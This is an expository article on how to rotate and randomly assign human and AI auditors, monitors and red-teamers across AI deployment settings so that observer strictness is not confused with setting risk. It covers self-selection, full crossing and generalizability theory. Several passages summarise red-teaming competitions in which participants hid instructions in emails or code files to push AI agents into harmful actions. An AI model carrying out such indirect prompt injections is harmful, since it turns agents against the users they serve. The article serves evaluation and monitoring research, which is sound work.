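# Rotating and randomly assigning auditors and monitors across AI deployment settings

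## The problem when each observer sees only one setting

Companies often deploy one AI system in several settings at once. A setting is a deployment context with its own users, tools and tasks. The same language model may answer refund questions for a shop, write code in a programmer's editor and summarise notes in a clinic. Because these settings differ, it may behave well in one and badly in another. Developers, clients and regulators learn about this behaviour from observers, the people or AI models that report on the system. An observer may be a human auditor, a human reviewer, a red-teamer who attacks the system to find its failures, or another AI model that works as an auditor, monitor or judge.

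In the simplest arrangement, each setting has its own observer, who works nowhere else. This is cheap and lets the observer get to know the setting. But if a clinic gets a bad report, the clinic may be a risky setting or its observer may be strict, and no amount of diligence by that observer can show which. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two causes vary together, so the data can't separate their effects. Rotating observers between settings and assigning them at random are ways to separate the two effects.

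### Seven settings and a model of the scores

A company might deploy an AI assistant in seven settings: customer support, a coding tool, a clinic, a tutoring service, a recruitment office, a bank and a legal help line. A different observer watches it in each setting and scores sessions from 0 (no problems) to 10 (serious problems throughout). A session is one conversation, task run or recording. All the sessions that one observer scores in one setting make up a cell. Seven observers and seven settings allow forty-nine cells, and this arrangement fills seven.

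A simple model breaks each score y into five parts:

y = mean + setting effect + observer severity + interaction + session noise

The mean is the average score over all settings and all observers. The setting effect is the number of points by which a setting lies above or below that mean when an average observer scores it. It reflects the circumstances of use as well as the conduct of the underlying model. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that evaluators who leave the context unspecified may attribute to the model what comes from workflow constraints, incentives or the way people use the tool. In hiring, for instance, an AI ranking can sway recruiters through the order in which applications reach them, as well as through its scores. So a high setting effect for the recruitment office means that the assistant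 goes wrong more often as used there, but it does not identify the cause.

Severity is how many more problems an observer reports than the average observer would on the same material, so a positive value means the observer is stricter than average. In the model, an observer's severity stays the same from one setting to another.

Differences in severity can persist even among highly trained raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the same 360 AI responses to invented mental-health prompts, using a calibrated rubric and shared instructions. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 0.40 is a common minimum. Much of the disagreement came from some raters consistently scoring higher than others, with gaps of up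 to 1.69 points on five-point scales. If each psychiatrist had rated a different chatbot, a gap of that size would have looked like a difference between chatbots. Reviewers of ordinary production recordings differ too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports that two reviewers who worked on the same batches from a job-interviewing agent were 0.79 standard deviations apart.

None of this is necessarily a mistake. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by coherent clinical outlooks, which Jafari and her co-workers describe as safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. Severity in the model is relative to the pool of observers, so a positive value does not mean that an observer is wrong.

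AI judges also differ in severity. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares four commercial models, using a panel with one AI judge from each of the same four providers. To guard against judges favouring their own provider's model, the researchers also scored each model with only the three judges from other providers. Each model then had a different trio of judges, and the trios differed in severity, so the researchers do not treat those scores as being on a common scale. When they instead dropped the same judge for all four models, the ranking stayed the same whichever judge they dropped. The models correspond to the settings in the running example, where a comparison likewise needs the same observers in each setting or some way to correct for using different ones.

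The interaction term captures differences between observers that change from one setting to another, which a single severity number per observer cannot do. An auditor who used to be a nurse may be strict in the clinic and about average in the coding tool. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about suicide and self-harm and least on responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Those are topics within one field rather than deployment settings, but there too the gap between two observers depends on what they are looking at.

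Session noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of an unusually awkward user or an observer's lapse in attention. It varies from session to session and averages out over many sessions.

To do any arithmetic one needs sizes for these parts. The following variances will serve from here on.

| Part of the score | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Setting effect | 0.64 | 0.8 |
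| Observer severity | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Interaction | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Session noise, one session | 4 | 2 |
| Session noise, mean of 20 sessions | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Each cell holds 20 sessions, so noise adds 4/20 = 0.20 to the variance of a cell mean. The interaction adds another 0.16, for a total of 0.36 beyond the variance from setting and severity.

These figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real deployment, where they could be quite different. In them, settings and observers vary by equal amounts, which is a convenient starting point when it is unclear which varies more. The model is also simplified, because it treats an observer's severity as adding a constant number of points. That stops being true near the ends of a 0 to 10 scale, where a strict observer's scores cannot go past the limit.

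### Two reports that fit opposite truths

Two of the seven settings are enough to show the failure. One observer reports an average of 6 for the coding tool. Another reports an average of 4 for customer support. Leave noise and interaction out for the moment, and let the mean be 5. Here are two sets of true values:

| | Mean | Setting effect | Severity | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal settings** | | | | |
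| Coding tool | 5 | 0 | +1 | 6 |
| Customer support | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| **Equal observers** | | | | |
| Coding tool | 5 | +1 | 0 | 6 |
| Customer support | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The reports of 6 and 4 could reflect a difference between the observers or between the settings. If the settings are equal, one observer is stricter than the other, and the coding tool needs no fixes that customer support doesn't also need. If the observers are equally strict, the coding tool has more problems, by two points on the scale.

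Many other combinations would produce the same reports of 6 and 4. For example, the coding tool could have a setting effect of −1 and its observer a severity of +2, while customer support has a setting effect of +1 and its observer a severity of −2. In that case, the coding tool is the *safer* of the two. Interaction alone can also produce these reports. Both observers and both settings may be average overall, while the first observer is a point stricter than usual on code and the second is a point more lenient than usual on customer support.

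If we add any number to a setting's effect and subtract the same number from its observer's severity, the report stays the same. When each setting has its own observer, who sees no other setting, we can do this separately for each setting. So with seven settings and no outside information about the observers, all 5,040 possible orders from safest to riskiest fit the seven reports equally well.

### Why more sessions do not help

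Collecting more data within a cell reduces only the noise. Increasing the number of sessions from 20 to 2,000 cuts the noise in a cell mean from 0.20 to 0.002. The 0.64 for severity and the 0.16 for interaction do not change, because the same observer, with the same standards, scored all 2,000 sessions.

Zhang and Esposito write the mean score of a batch as the sum of the agent's true state, the raters' severities weighted by their shares of the batch, and an error with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of sessions. Adding sessions therefore reduces only the error variance. With a single rater, the share is 1, so the mean includes that rater's full severity however large n is.

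A bigger sample makes false positives more likely if the analyst ignores severity and treats session noise as the only source of error. With 20 sessions per cell, this analyst calculates the standard error of the difference between two settings as √(0.20 + 0.20), or 0.63 points, and declares a difference significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.24 points. But severity and interaction also push the two reports apart, so even if the settings are equal, the real standard deviation of the difference is √2.0, or 1.41 points. With normally distributed effects, the analyst then finds a false difference 38 per cent of the time. With 2,000 sessions per cell, the threshold falls to 0.12 points but the real standard deviation falls only to 1.27, and the false positive rate rises to 92 per cent. This happens because the larger study estimates the difference between two cells very precisely,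 and the analyst mistakes it for a difference between two settings.

An analyst who knows the variances in the table can draw some inference about the settings. A cell mean has a total variance of 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 1.64, of which the setting accounts for 39 per cent. The best estimate therefore attributes 0.78 of the reported two-point difference between the coding tool and customer support to the settings, 0.78 to the observers, and the rest to interaction and noise. There is still about a 19 per cent chance that the coding tool is the safer setting. Even if the two averages had come from an unlimited number of sessions, that chance would only fall to about 15 per cent.

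In practice, the analyst cannot learn all of these variances from this scheme. The scatter of sessions within a cell estimates the noise, and the scatter among the seven cell means estimates the total, 1.64. Subtracting the noise leaves 1.44 for settings, severity and interaction together, and the reports give no way to divide it among them. The 19 per cent figure is also correct only if strict observers are no more likely than lenient ones to end up in risky settings, which is often false when people choose where they work.

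### Monitors and red-teamers

So far, "severity" has meant a scoring habit. That definition fits monitors, because a monitor scores behaviour it did not provoke, and a second monitor could read the same transcript. If one gives the transcript a 7 and the other a 4, the three-point difference comes from the scoring, whether the cause is severity, interaction or a passing lapse.

A red-teamer's average score means something different from a monitor's, because a red-teamer tries to provoke failures. If her sessions with the banking assistant average 6, she may have been skilled enough to find an attack that most of her colleagues would have missed, she may have had four days where others get one, or she may count a half-hearted refusal as a failure where others let it pass. Her result mixes skill, effort and standards, and only the standards resemble a monitor's severity. The sessions she scored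 would not exist without her, so for a red-teamer the "same material" in the definition of severity has to mean the same system in the same setting, attacked by somebody else.

Two practical differences follow. Giving her transcripts to a second person will reveal whether her standards are unusual, but it cannot show whether another attacker would have got as far. And low scores become harder to read. A 2 from a monitor means that he saw few problems in what happened, whereas a 2 from a red-teamer can mean a robust system or a weak attack. One would also expect more interaction among red-teamers than among monitors, since someone who knows how to plant malicious instructions in a code repository may have no idea how to mislead a clinical assistant. (The variances in the running example make no allowance for this; they suit monitors better.)

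Published reports seldom describe the auditor well enough for a reader to correct for these effects. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, and three described their background. Three gave details of how the auditors were selected or of their contracts and conflicts of interest, but these details tended to concern people hired for human baselines rather than the core auditing team. Only seven specified the auditors' resources, such as their level of model access, computing power and time. The experts interviewed for the paper thought that the quality of an audit depends heavily on the auditor, and that the time available affects how thorough it is.

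Fuller disclosure would help a reader guess an evaluator's severity but would not measure it. Even if an evaluator embedded in a single AI company published a complete curriculum vitae, there would be no scores of his from anywhere else to compare with the ones he gives there.

### Parents, teachers and survey interviewers

Child psychiatrists have long known this problem. Suppose a mother describes her son as defiant and restless, while his teacher describes him as quiet. The boy may behave differently at home and at school, or the mother and the teacher may differ in what they call defiance. Because each of them sees him in only one place, their reports cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers therefore distinguish the *context* in which someone observes the child from the observer's *perspective*.

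Their remedy is to mix and match informants so that any two contexts have at least one perspective in common, and any two perspectives have at least one context in common. With c contexts and p perspectives there are c × p possible combinations, but c + p − 1 well-chosen ones are enough. For home and school, seen by the child and by others, three of the four combinations suffice: the child on himself at home, the child on himself at school, and the teacher on the child at school. The child's two reports cover both contexts from one perspective, and the two school reports cover one context from both perspectives.

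The usual panel of mother, father, teacher and clinician fails this test if the perspectives are family and non-family. The family sees the child at home and the others see him elsewhere, so perspective and context coincide. Adding the father gives a useful second opinion on home but doesn't connect home with school. Similarly, a second auditor who works only in the clinic cannot connect the clinic with the coding tool.

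Survey researchers face this problem on a larger scale. Interviewers influence the answers they collect, and organisers usually assign each interviewer to one area to save effort in the field. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, an analysis of the sixth round of the European Social Survey, reports that the mean number of regions per interviewer was 1.017 or lower in a quarter of the countries it covers, and 1.256 or lower in three quarters. A mean of 1.017 implies that fewer than two interviewers in a hundred worked in a second region, if nobody worked in more than two. Having every interviewer work in every area is generally unfeasible for a country-wide survey.

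Interviewers and areas overlap more within a region, because interviewers visit, on average, more than one of the small areas from which the survey draws its respondents (1.42 in Germany and 17.40 in Albania). That was enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from interviewers and how much from areas. In 13 of 15 countries, interviewer variance was statistically significant for a larger share of the questions than area variance was. In the United Kingdom, interviewer variance was significant at the 1 per cent level for 71 per cent of the questions, and area variance for 19 per cent. Most of the questions concerned attitudes, and *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* cautions against applying the results even to other types of survey in the same countries, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI auditors differ in severity.

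The British sample had 150 interviewers, and where many of them shared a region, the effects of strict and lenient interviewers partly cancelled out, which is an advantage over the seven-setting scheme. With ten independently chosen observers in a setting instead of one, the variance in the setting's average score due to observer severity would fall from 0.64 to 0.064.

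## When strict observers choose the risky settings

Averaging over ten observers has that effect only if strict and lenient people are equally likely to end up in each setting, and often they aren't. An auditor who worries about medical harm may ask for the clinic, and a manager may send the toughest reviewer to the setting with the most complaints. The observers in a risky setting then tend to be strict, and adding more observers in the same way doesn't help. Here, self-selection includes both observers choosing their own settings and other people placing them for reasons tied to their severity.

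### How large the bias is

Take any two settings and subtract the average score in one from the average score in the other. The overall mean cancels, which leaves

reported difference = true difference + difference in mean severity of the observers who went there + interaction and noise

The true difference is one setting effect minus the other. The severity term is zero only if the two groups of observers are equally strict on average.

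Now give each setting one observer and use the variances from the running example, 0.64 for settings and 0.64 for severity. Suppose that severity and risk have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0, strict observers would have no tendency to land in risky settings, and at 1, severity would rise exactly in step with risk.) The variance of the reports is the sum of the two variances plus twice the correlation times the two standard deviations:

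0.64 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92

So the settings appear to vary three times as much as they really do.

The measured gap between a risky setting and a safe one grows too. Because the two standard deviations are equal, the observer in a setting one point above the mean will typically be half a point stricter than average. If the clinic is 0.8 points above the mean and the tutoring service 0.8 points below it, their observers' expected severities are +0.4 and −0.4, and the expected measured gap is 2.4 points instead of the true 1.6. In general, the expected measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 + correlation × (standard deviation of severity ÷ standard deviation of settings).

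| Correlation of severity with risk | Variance of the reports | Compared with the true 0.64 | Expected report of a true gap of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.92 | three times | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.28 | twice | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.64 | the same | 0.8 |

These figures leave out interaction and noise, which add 0.36 to each variance.

With no correlation, the reported gap is right on average, although any single pair of reports can still be far off. The last row, where the correlation is −0.5, is the most misleading. Lenient observers tend to work in the risky settings, and the variance of the reports happens to equal the true variance between settings. An analyst who already knew that the true variance was 0.64 would find the same variance in the reports and might conclude that the observers make no difference, even though the reports show only half of the true gap between the clinic and the tutoring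 service.

The coding tool had a 19 per cent chance of being safer than customer support, despite its worse report, if observers' severity is unrelated to the risk of their settings. That chance falls to 11 per cent if the correlation between severity and risk is +0.5, and rises to 27 per cent if it is −0.5. Strict observers in risky settings exaggerate differences that tend to be real, so they distort the ranking of settings less than the estimated size of the differences. Lenient observers in risky settings distort both. A reader cannot tell which correlation applies from seven reports by seven observers.

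Adding more observers doesn't fix this either. Suppose each setting has ten observers, and each observer's strictness has a correlation of +0.5 with the setting's risk but is otherwise independent of the others'. Their individual differences average out, and the variance of the reports falls from 1.92 to about 1.49, but the expected gap stays at 2.4. With a correlation of −0.5, the expected gap stays at 0.8 and the variance drops to 0.21, a third of the true variance.

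The interaction between observer and setting can add a separate bias. If the former nurse asks for the clinic, where she is stricter than elsewhere, the interaction no longer averages to zero across the clinic's observers, and the clinic's score rises even though her overall severity is typical.

### How observers and risky settings find each other

The most direct reason strict observers choose risky settings is probably concern about the danger. Someone who thinks bad medical advice is the worst thing an AI assistant can produce has reason to request the clinic and to grade its sessions harshly, even if they don't want to distort the result.

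Assigning observers by expertise can also put stricter observers in riskier settings, if specialists notice more problems. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how internal teams usually set the first testing priorities, based on where they expect new capabilities and where earlier models broke the content policy. The company then recruits outside red-teamers to match. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it sends particular kinds of people to the domains that already look dangerous.

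Other campaigns leave the choice to the volunteers. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teamers doing exploratory work often get open-ended instructions and may test the model as they like. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had already noted that this freedom may lead red-teamers to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if rewards favour quick finds.

Rewards for finding failures can draw skilled red-teamers to either the risky settings or the robust ones. A red-teamer paid for each success should go where success is easiest, and if skilled red-teamers are better at spotting such settings, they will be concentrated in the riskier ones. A prize for being the first to break a system could instead draw the best attackers to the most robust one. That would leave less skilled attackers in the riskier settings and shrink the observed differences between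 settings.

Managers also match people to problems. *The anchoring method*, a statistical paper on survey interviewers, mentions that survey organisers commonly assign experienced interviewers to more difficult respondents. Shifts have a similar effect, since daytime interviewers meet more people without jobs. As a result, the standard analysis finds similarities among the answers an interviewer collects that are unrelated to how she asks the questions. However, Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, cite research in which experienced patent examiners were more lenient on average, partly because of time constraints. A manager who relies on seniority to pick a strict reviewer for the worst problem may therefore send a lenient one.

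A client who can choose the observer has the opposite motive from a worried auditor. Such a client, like the factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that once chose their own pollution auditors, will tend to prefer a lenient observer. If all clients searched equally hard for leniency, every score would fall by about the same amount and the gaps between settings would remain. But the client with the riskiest setting has the most to lose from a strict report, and so the most reason to keep looking. This produces the negative correlation in the table, which hides risk.

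### Competitions in which attackers choose their targets

Public red-teaming competitions let large numbers of people choose which settings to test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 AI models. The participants hid instructions in material the model would read while it worked, such as an email or a code file. The 41 scenarios covered three settings: in 18 the model used tools such as shopping or health-care software, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Participants could switch between models and scenarios whenever they wanted.

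The organisers showed each participant the models under randomly assigned false names, in alphabetical order, with the first already selected. This stopped people from seeking out a model with a poor reputation and made each person's starting model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's failure rate and its number of attackers. They infer that the differences in robustness come from the models themselves. That seems reasonable, though a participant could still discover after a few attempts which models were easy to break, and keep attacking one of those. The number of attackers also doesn't measure their skill.

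The scenarios were not masked in this way. Participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew the harmful action they had to bring about before they wrote an attack, so they knew a good deal about a scenario when they chose it. Attacks succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts with tools, 3.13 per cent with computer use and 2.51 per cent with code. The confidence intervals are narrow (2.41 to 2.62 per cent for code) because there were so many attempts. Like the tiny standard errors from 2,000 sessions per cell, they do not account for who did the attacking.

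Dziemian and colleagues caution that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person supplied all 63 submissions in a family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. They suggest that success rates for code may be low because the coding scenarios resembled data from the models' safety training or real transcripts, and also because participants spread their attempts unevenly. The first explanation concerns the setting and the second concerns the observers, and the three success rates are not enough to separate them. The underlying records might be, because they would allow comparisons of the same person's results across settings when that person attacked in more than one.

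*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition held in March and April 2025, with almost 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attempts, 22 models and 44 scenarios. It offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, speed and first breaks. One model, OpenAI's o3, joined late, which the paper says may have inflated its failure rate. A likely reason is that its attackers had already practised on the other models for weeks. If so, o3 would have faced more skilled attackers because of timing alone, even if none of them preferred it as a target. The organisers also introduced new behaviours each week, so timing may bias comparisons between early and late scenarios in the same way.

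### Reviewers who bid for papers

Academic peer review has a longer record of observers choosing what they review. At many computer-science conferences, reviewers bid on papers before the organisers assign them, marking the submissions they would like to review or would rather avoid. Cabanac and Preuss (2013), in *Capitalizing on Order Effects in the Bids of Peer-Reviewed Conferences*, analysed 42 conferences with 157,332 bids and 19,108 reviews by 2,989 referees. Papers further down the list attracted fewer bids. The lists usually followed the order of submission, so a paper's submission date affected who reviewed it.

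People who choose a paper also review it differently. *A SUPER* Algorithm to Optimize Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2020) reports Cabanac and Preuss's finding that reviewers who bid positively are more likely to be highly confident and to express strong opinions for acceptance or rejection. In the terms of the model, choice is correlated with scoring habits, but not in a single direction. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) notes that a reviewer can bid for a paper to help a method she uses or to hurt one she opposes. An organiser who knows only that reviewers chose which papers to review therefore can't tell whether the scores are too high or too low.

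At NIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, 27 per cent of the reviewers made 90 per cent of all bids on papers, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017). The paper also reports that 148 reviewers made no bids and 1,201 made at most two positive ones. A company that assigns volunteers to its riskiest settings first will probably draw on a similarly keen minority and leave the remaining settings to everybody else.

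### Patent examiners

Patent offices provide a stronger test, because researchers assumed for years that they matched applications to examiners at random. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, each application goes first to an art unit, a team that covers one technology, and a supervisor then assigns it to an examiner. Some supervisors told interviewers that they assigned applications more or less at random, or gave the oldest waiting application to the next free examiner. Several studies treated the supervisor's choice as nearly random and used it to estimate how a patent benefits its owner.

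Righi and Simcoe checked the assumption of random matching using data on 2,717,032 applications, 12,338 examiners and 590 art units. Within each art unit and year, they tested whether applications from the same narrow technology class went to fewer examiners than they would by chance. If the matching were random, 1 per cent of these tests would reject randomness at the 1 per cent level, but about 25 per cent did. When they grouped applications by filing company instead, 10 to 20 per cent did.

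Whether specialised examiners are also stricter matters more here. An examiner who was one standard deviation more specialised had a grant rate 3 percentage points lower. A given examiner was about equally generous to applications inside and outside her main class, so the difference looks more like severity than like interaction. Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists more easily find earlier inventions that block a patent. But because the matching was not random, specialists may have received weaker applications, and the study cannot fully separate this explanation from strictness.

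Two of Righi and Simcoe's results are more reassuring. Examiners also differed in the economic value and breadth of the patent applications they received, but much of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared applications within the same technology class. They also found very little sign that supervisors steered the broadest or most valuable applications to particular examiners. Non-random matching biases a comparison only if it is related to the outcome, and a recorded reason for the matching, such as technology class, is easier to adjust for than an unrecorded one. Technology class did not explain all of the matching, though, because they still found specialisation within the narrow classes.

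### How to check existing records

A company with past reports can look for the same pattern. It needs a list of who scored which sessions, where and when, and preferably a note of who decided that. The first step is a table with a row for each observer, a column for each setting and the mean score in each cell. Here is an invented one:

| Observer | Customer support | Tutoring | Bank | Clinic | Legal help line |
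|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | – | 8 | – |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| C | 4 | 3 | – | – | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | 6 |

The next step is to check which observers worked in more than one setting. Observer D worked only on the legal help line, so the table can't separate D's severity from the risk of that setting. If every observer had worked in only one setting, the check would end here, and the company would need one of the methods for observers who cannot move.

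For the others, estimate severity from the settings they shared with colleagues. Observer A scored one point above the group's average in both customer support and tutoring, and B scored one point below it in both. It is important to leave out the setting under examination. Someone who took A's average over all three settings would get 5.7, partly because the clinic had a high score, and would then "discover" that strict observers work in the clinic. Comparing A with colleagues on shared ground avoids this circle. (Researchers who study patents do something similar when they compute an examiner's grant rate without the application in question.)

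The next step is to compare these severities with the prior risk of the settings each observer went to. Prior risk is assessed before the assignment and without these observers' reports, for instance from incident counts or from the harm that a wrong answer could do. If this assessment put the clinic at the top and the bank near the bottom, the assignment shows positive self-selection, because the strict observer went to the clinic and the lenient one to the bank. The two observers differ by two points elsewhere. If that difference carries over, it accounts for half of the four-point gap between the clinic and the bank.

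With more data, the company can calculate the correlation between observers' strictness and the risk of their settings, and compare it with what chance would give. One simple way is to shuffle the observers many times among the settings for which they were qualified and available, and count how often the shuffled records show a correlation as strong as the real one. The company should also examine which settings observers request. In *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022), nearly half of the malicious bidders asked for exactly three papers, the number they were going to receive, while honest bidders were much more likely to bid for others too. An auditor who will accept only one setting may have a good reason, but the company should ask for it.

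If this check finds no self-selection, that is only weak evidence that there is none. With seven settings and one correlation for each, an observed value of 0.5 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.9, so one company's records will rarely rule out self-selection. The check also misses the former nurse who is strict only in the clinic, because her scores elsewhere look ordinary. For red-teamers, the result reflects skill and effort as well as standards.

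### Should experts go where the risk is?

Many people would defend matching experts to risky settings. A clinician can spot a wrong dose that a programmer would miss, and a report that misses the worst failures is of little use, even if a fair lottery chose the person who wrote it. Evidence from peer review supports this up to a point. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) finds that reviews improve when the assignment gives more weight to how similar a paper is to the reviewer's own publications.

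But this is a reason to use qualified observers, not to let them choose their settings. Choice is also a poor guide to competence. *Mapping the Bid Behavior of Conference Referees*, which examined a 2005 conference on digital libraries, found only a weak relationship between referees' bids and their expertise, and 19 referees had declared themselves expert in the subject of every submission. A company can instead limit the pool to auditors with the relevant expertise and pick from it at random. If five of its twelve auditors have clinical training, it draws the clinic's observer from those five, and how worried each one is about the setting doesn't affect their chance of being sent.

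Conference organisers already use parts of this scheme. At AAAI 2021, an AI conference, they scored each pairing of reviewer and paper from 0 to 1 and excluded pairings below 0.15, as *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) explains. Among the remaining pairings, they looked for the best total score instead of drawing lots. A year later, the same conference added some randomness to the assignment to make fraud harder. For 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* estimates that this lowered the quality of reviews only marginally. Because the organisers had only loosened an optimal match, a full lottery among qualified people might reduce quality somewhat more.

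Free choice works better for some purposes. A developer who wants to find as many failures as possible before a launch should probably let skilled attackers choose which settings to test, since it can fix each failure without knowing how the setting compares with others. But the resulting counts are a poor basis for ranking settings.

A lottery within the pool stops strict clinicians from crowding out lenient ones, but it leaves a bias if clinicians as a group are stricter than programmers. If the average severity is +0.4 among the clinicians and −0.4 among the programmers, and each group stays in its own field, the measured difference between the clinic and the coding tool will be 0.8 points too large on average. To measure the difference in severity, the company also has to have some clinicians score sessions in settings such as customer support, where programmers can work beside them because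 no medical knowledge is necessary.

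## Full crossing: every observer in every setting

The most thorough way to make clinicians' and programmers' reports comparable is a fully crossed design, in which every observer reports on every setting. With seven observers and seven settings, the company fills all 49 observer-setting cells instead of seven, and at 20 sessions per cell the observers score 980 sessions in total. They all use the same scoring guide and score the same number of sessions in each setting. They visit the settings in different orders because practice and fatigue can change how people score.

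Strict observers can't gather in the risky settings under this design, because nobody chooses a setting. Self-selection can affect only who joins the pool, unless an observer declines to work in one of the settings, such as the clinic.

### Why severity cancels

The analyst subtracts each observer's average score in one setting from her average in another. Suppose again that the overall mean is 5, the clinic lies 0.8 points above it and the tutoring service 0.8 points below. Leaving out interaction and noise, an observer with a severity of +1 reports 6.8 for the clinic and 5.2 for the tutoring service. An observer with a severity of −1 reports 4.8 and 3.2. The two observers disagree about both settings, but each observer's scores differ by 1.6 points, which is the true gap between the settings.

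In terms of the model,

clinic report − tutoring report = difference in setting effects + difference in interaction + difference in noise

The observer's severity is part of both reports, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The analyst then averages these differences over all the observers, without needing to know how strict each one is.

Near the top of the scale, severity doesn't cancel completely, and a strict observer will report too small a gap between settings. Elsewhere, severity cancels from differences between settings, but the clinic's average still depends on how strict the pool of observers is. Crossing therefore helps less when a company wants to know whether the clinic exceeds a fixed limit.

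### The same sessions or new ones

The company can fill every cell in two ways when several observers report on one setting. It can give them all the same 20 stored transcripts from the clinic, or it can have each observer work on 20 sessions of her own. A monitor would draw her sessions from the clinic's logs, and a red-teamer would produce hers by attacking the assistant there.

Shared transcripts are better for comparing monitors with each other. Separate sessions add chance differences to that comparison but cover more of what happens in the clinic. Red-teamers need new sessions because shared transcripts would test only their standards.

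Researchers in diagnostic imaging face the same choice. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* covers 79 studies. In 67 of them, observers only interpreted the same images again. In 11, they also repeated the imaging itself, which researchers do when people may differ in how they perform the test as well as how they read it. A red-teamer performs the test, and she also reads the result if she scores her own sessions.

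### When observers disagree about the difference

Because of interaction, two observers may report different gaps between the same two settings. Here is a small crossed design with two observers:

| | Tutoring service | Clinic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict observer | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Lenient observer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The clinic scores one point higher on average, but that difference comes entirely from the strict observer, who scored the clinic two points higher. The lenient observer found no difference.

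If each setting had only one observer, the result would depend on which observer was assigned to which setting. The clinic would look four points worse than the tutoring service (8 against 4) if the strict observer were in the clinic and the lenient one in the tutoring service, but two points better (4 against 6) if they were swapped. The crossed design shows that most of that swing comes from severity, and that some disagreement remains after severity has cancelled.

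Full crossing doesn't show which observer is right. The strict observer may recognise dangerous medical advice that the lenient one misses, in which case the gap of two is closer to the truth. Or she may be nervous about anything medical and mark down sound answers. The lenient observer may also be giving nearly everything a 4. The four numbers are consistent with all of these explanations. Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because the average depends on who is in the pool. A second strict observer who also reported 6 and 8 would raise the average gap to 1.33, even though nothing in the clinic had changed. The company needs other evidence to find out who is right, such as a specialist's check of the disputed sessions against medical guidelines.

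The disagreement could also be partly noise. If each observer scores a separate set of 20 sessions in each setting, noise alone would make the two observers' gaps differ by two points or more about one time in forty. So the company should look at the sessions behind the disagreement, rather than report only that the clinic is one point worse.

### More sessions or more observers

With several observers, the interaction partly averages out. If J observers each score n sessions of their own in each setting, the variance of the estimated difference between two settings is

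2 × (interaction variance + session variance ÷ n) ÷ J

The factor of 2 comes from the two cells per observer in the difference, each with its own interaction and noise. The division by J comes from averaging over independent observers. Severity variance does not appear in the formula.

With the variances from the running example, three observers and 20 sessions per cell, this is 2 × (0.16 + 4/20) ÷ 3 = 0.24. The company can then double the amount of work in two ways:

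| Observers | Sessions per cell | Sessions in the two settings | Variance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 40 | 240 | 0.173 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 20 | 240 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Doubling the number of observers halves the variance, whereas twice as many sessions per cell would cut it by only a little more than a quarter, because the interaction part stays the same. Three observers would need 200 sessions per cell to match six observers with 20, which is five times as much scoring in total.

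The formula treats the observers as a sample from a larger pool because the company wants a result that would hold for other observers too. Whether to treat raters as such a sample or as fixed depends on what the researcher wants to infer (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024, *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*). Suppose a company always uses the same three AI judges and only wants to know how those three would score the settings. The judges' interactions with the settings are then part of the answer rather than a source of error, and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.13. The estimate is more precise, but it answers a narrower question.

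### Generalizability theory

The variances so far were assumed, but a company with crossed data can estimate them using generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, this method divides error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions, whereas classical test theory has a single error term. A generalizability study (G study) first estimates how much each source contributes, and a decision study (D study) then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

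For a crossed table of observers and settings, the G study works like this:

1. Measure how much sessions vary within each cell, and divide by the number of sessions per cell. In the running example, this gives 0.20, the noise in a cell mean.
2. Take the average of each observer and each setting out of the table of cell means, and measure the variance that remains (with an adjustment for the averages already removed). This is interaction plus noise, or about 0.36. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 0.16 for interaction.
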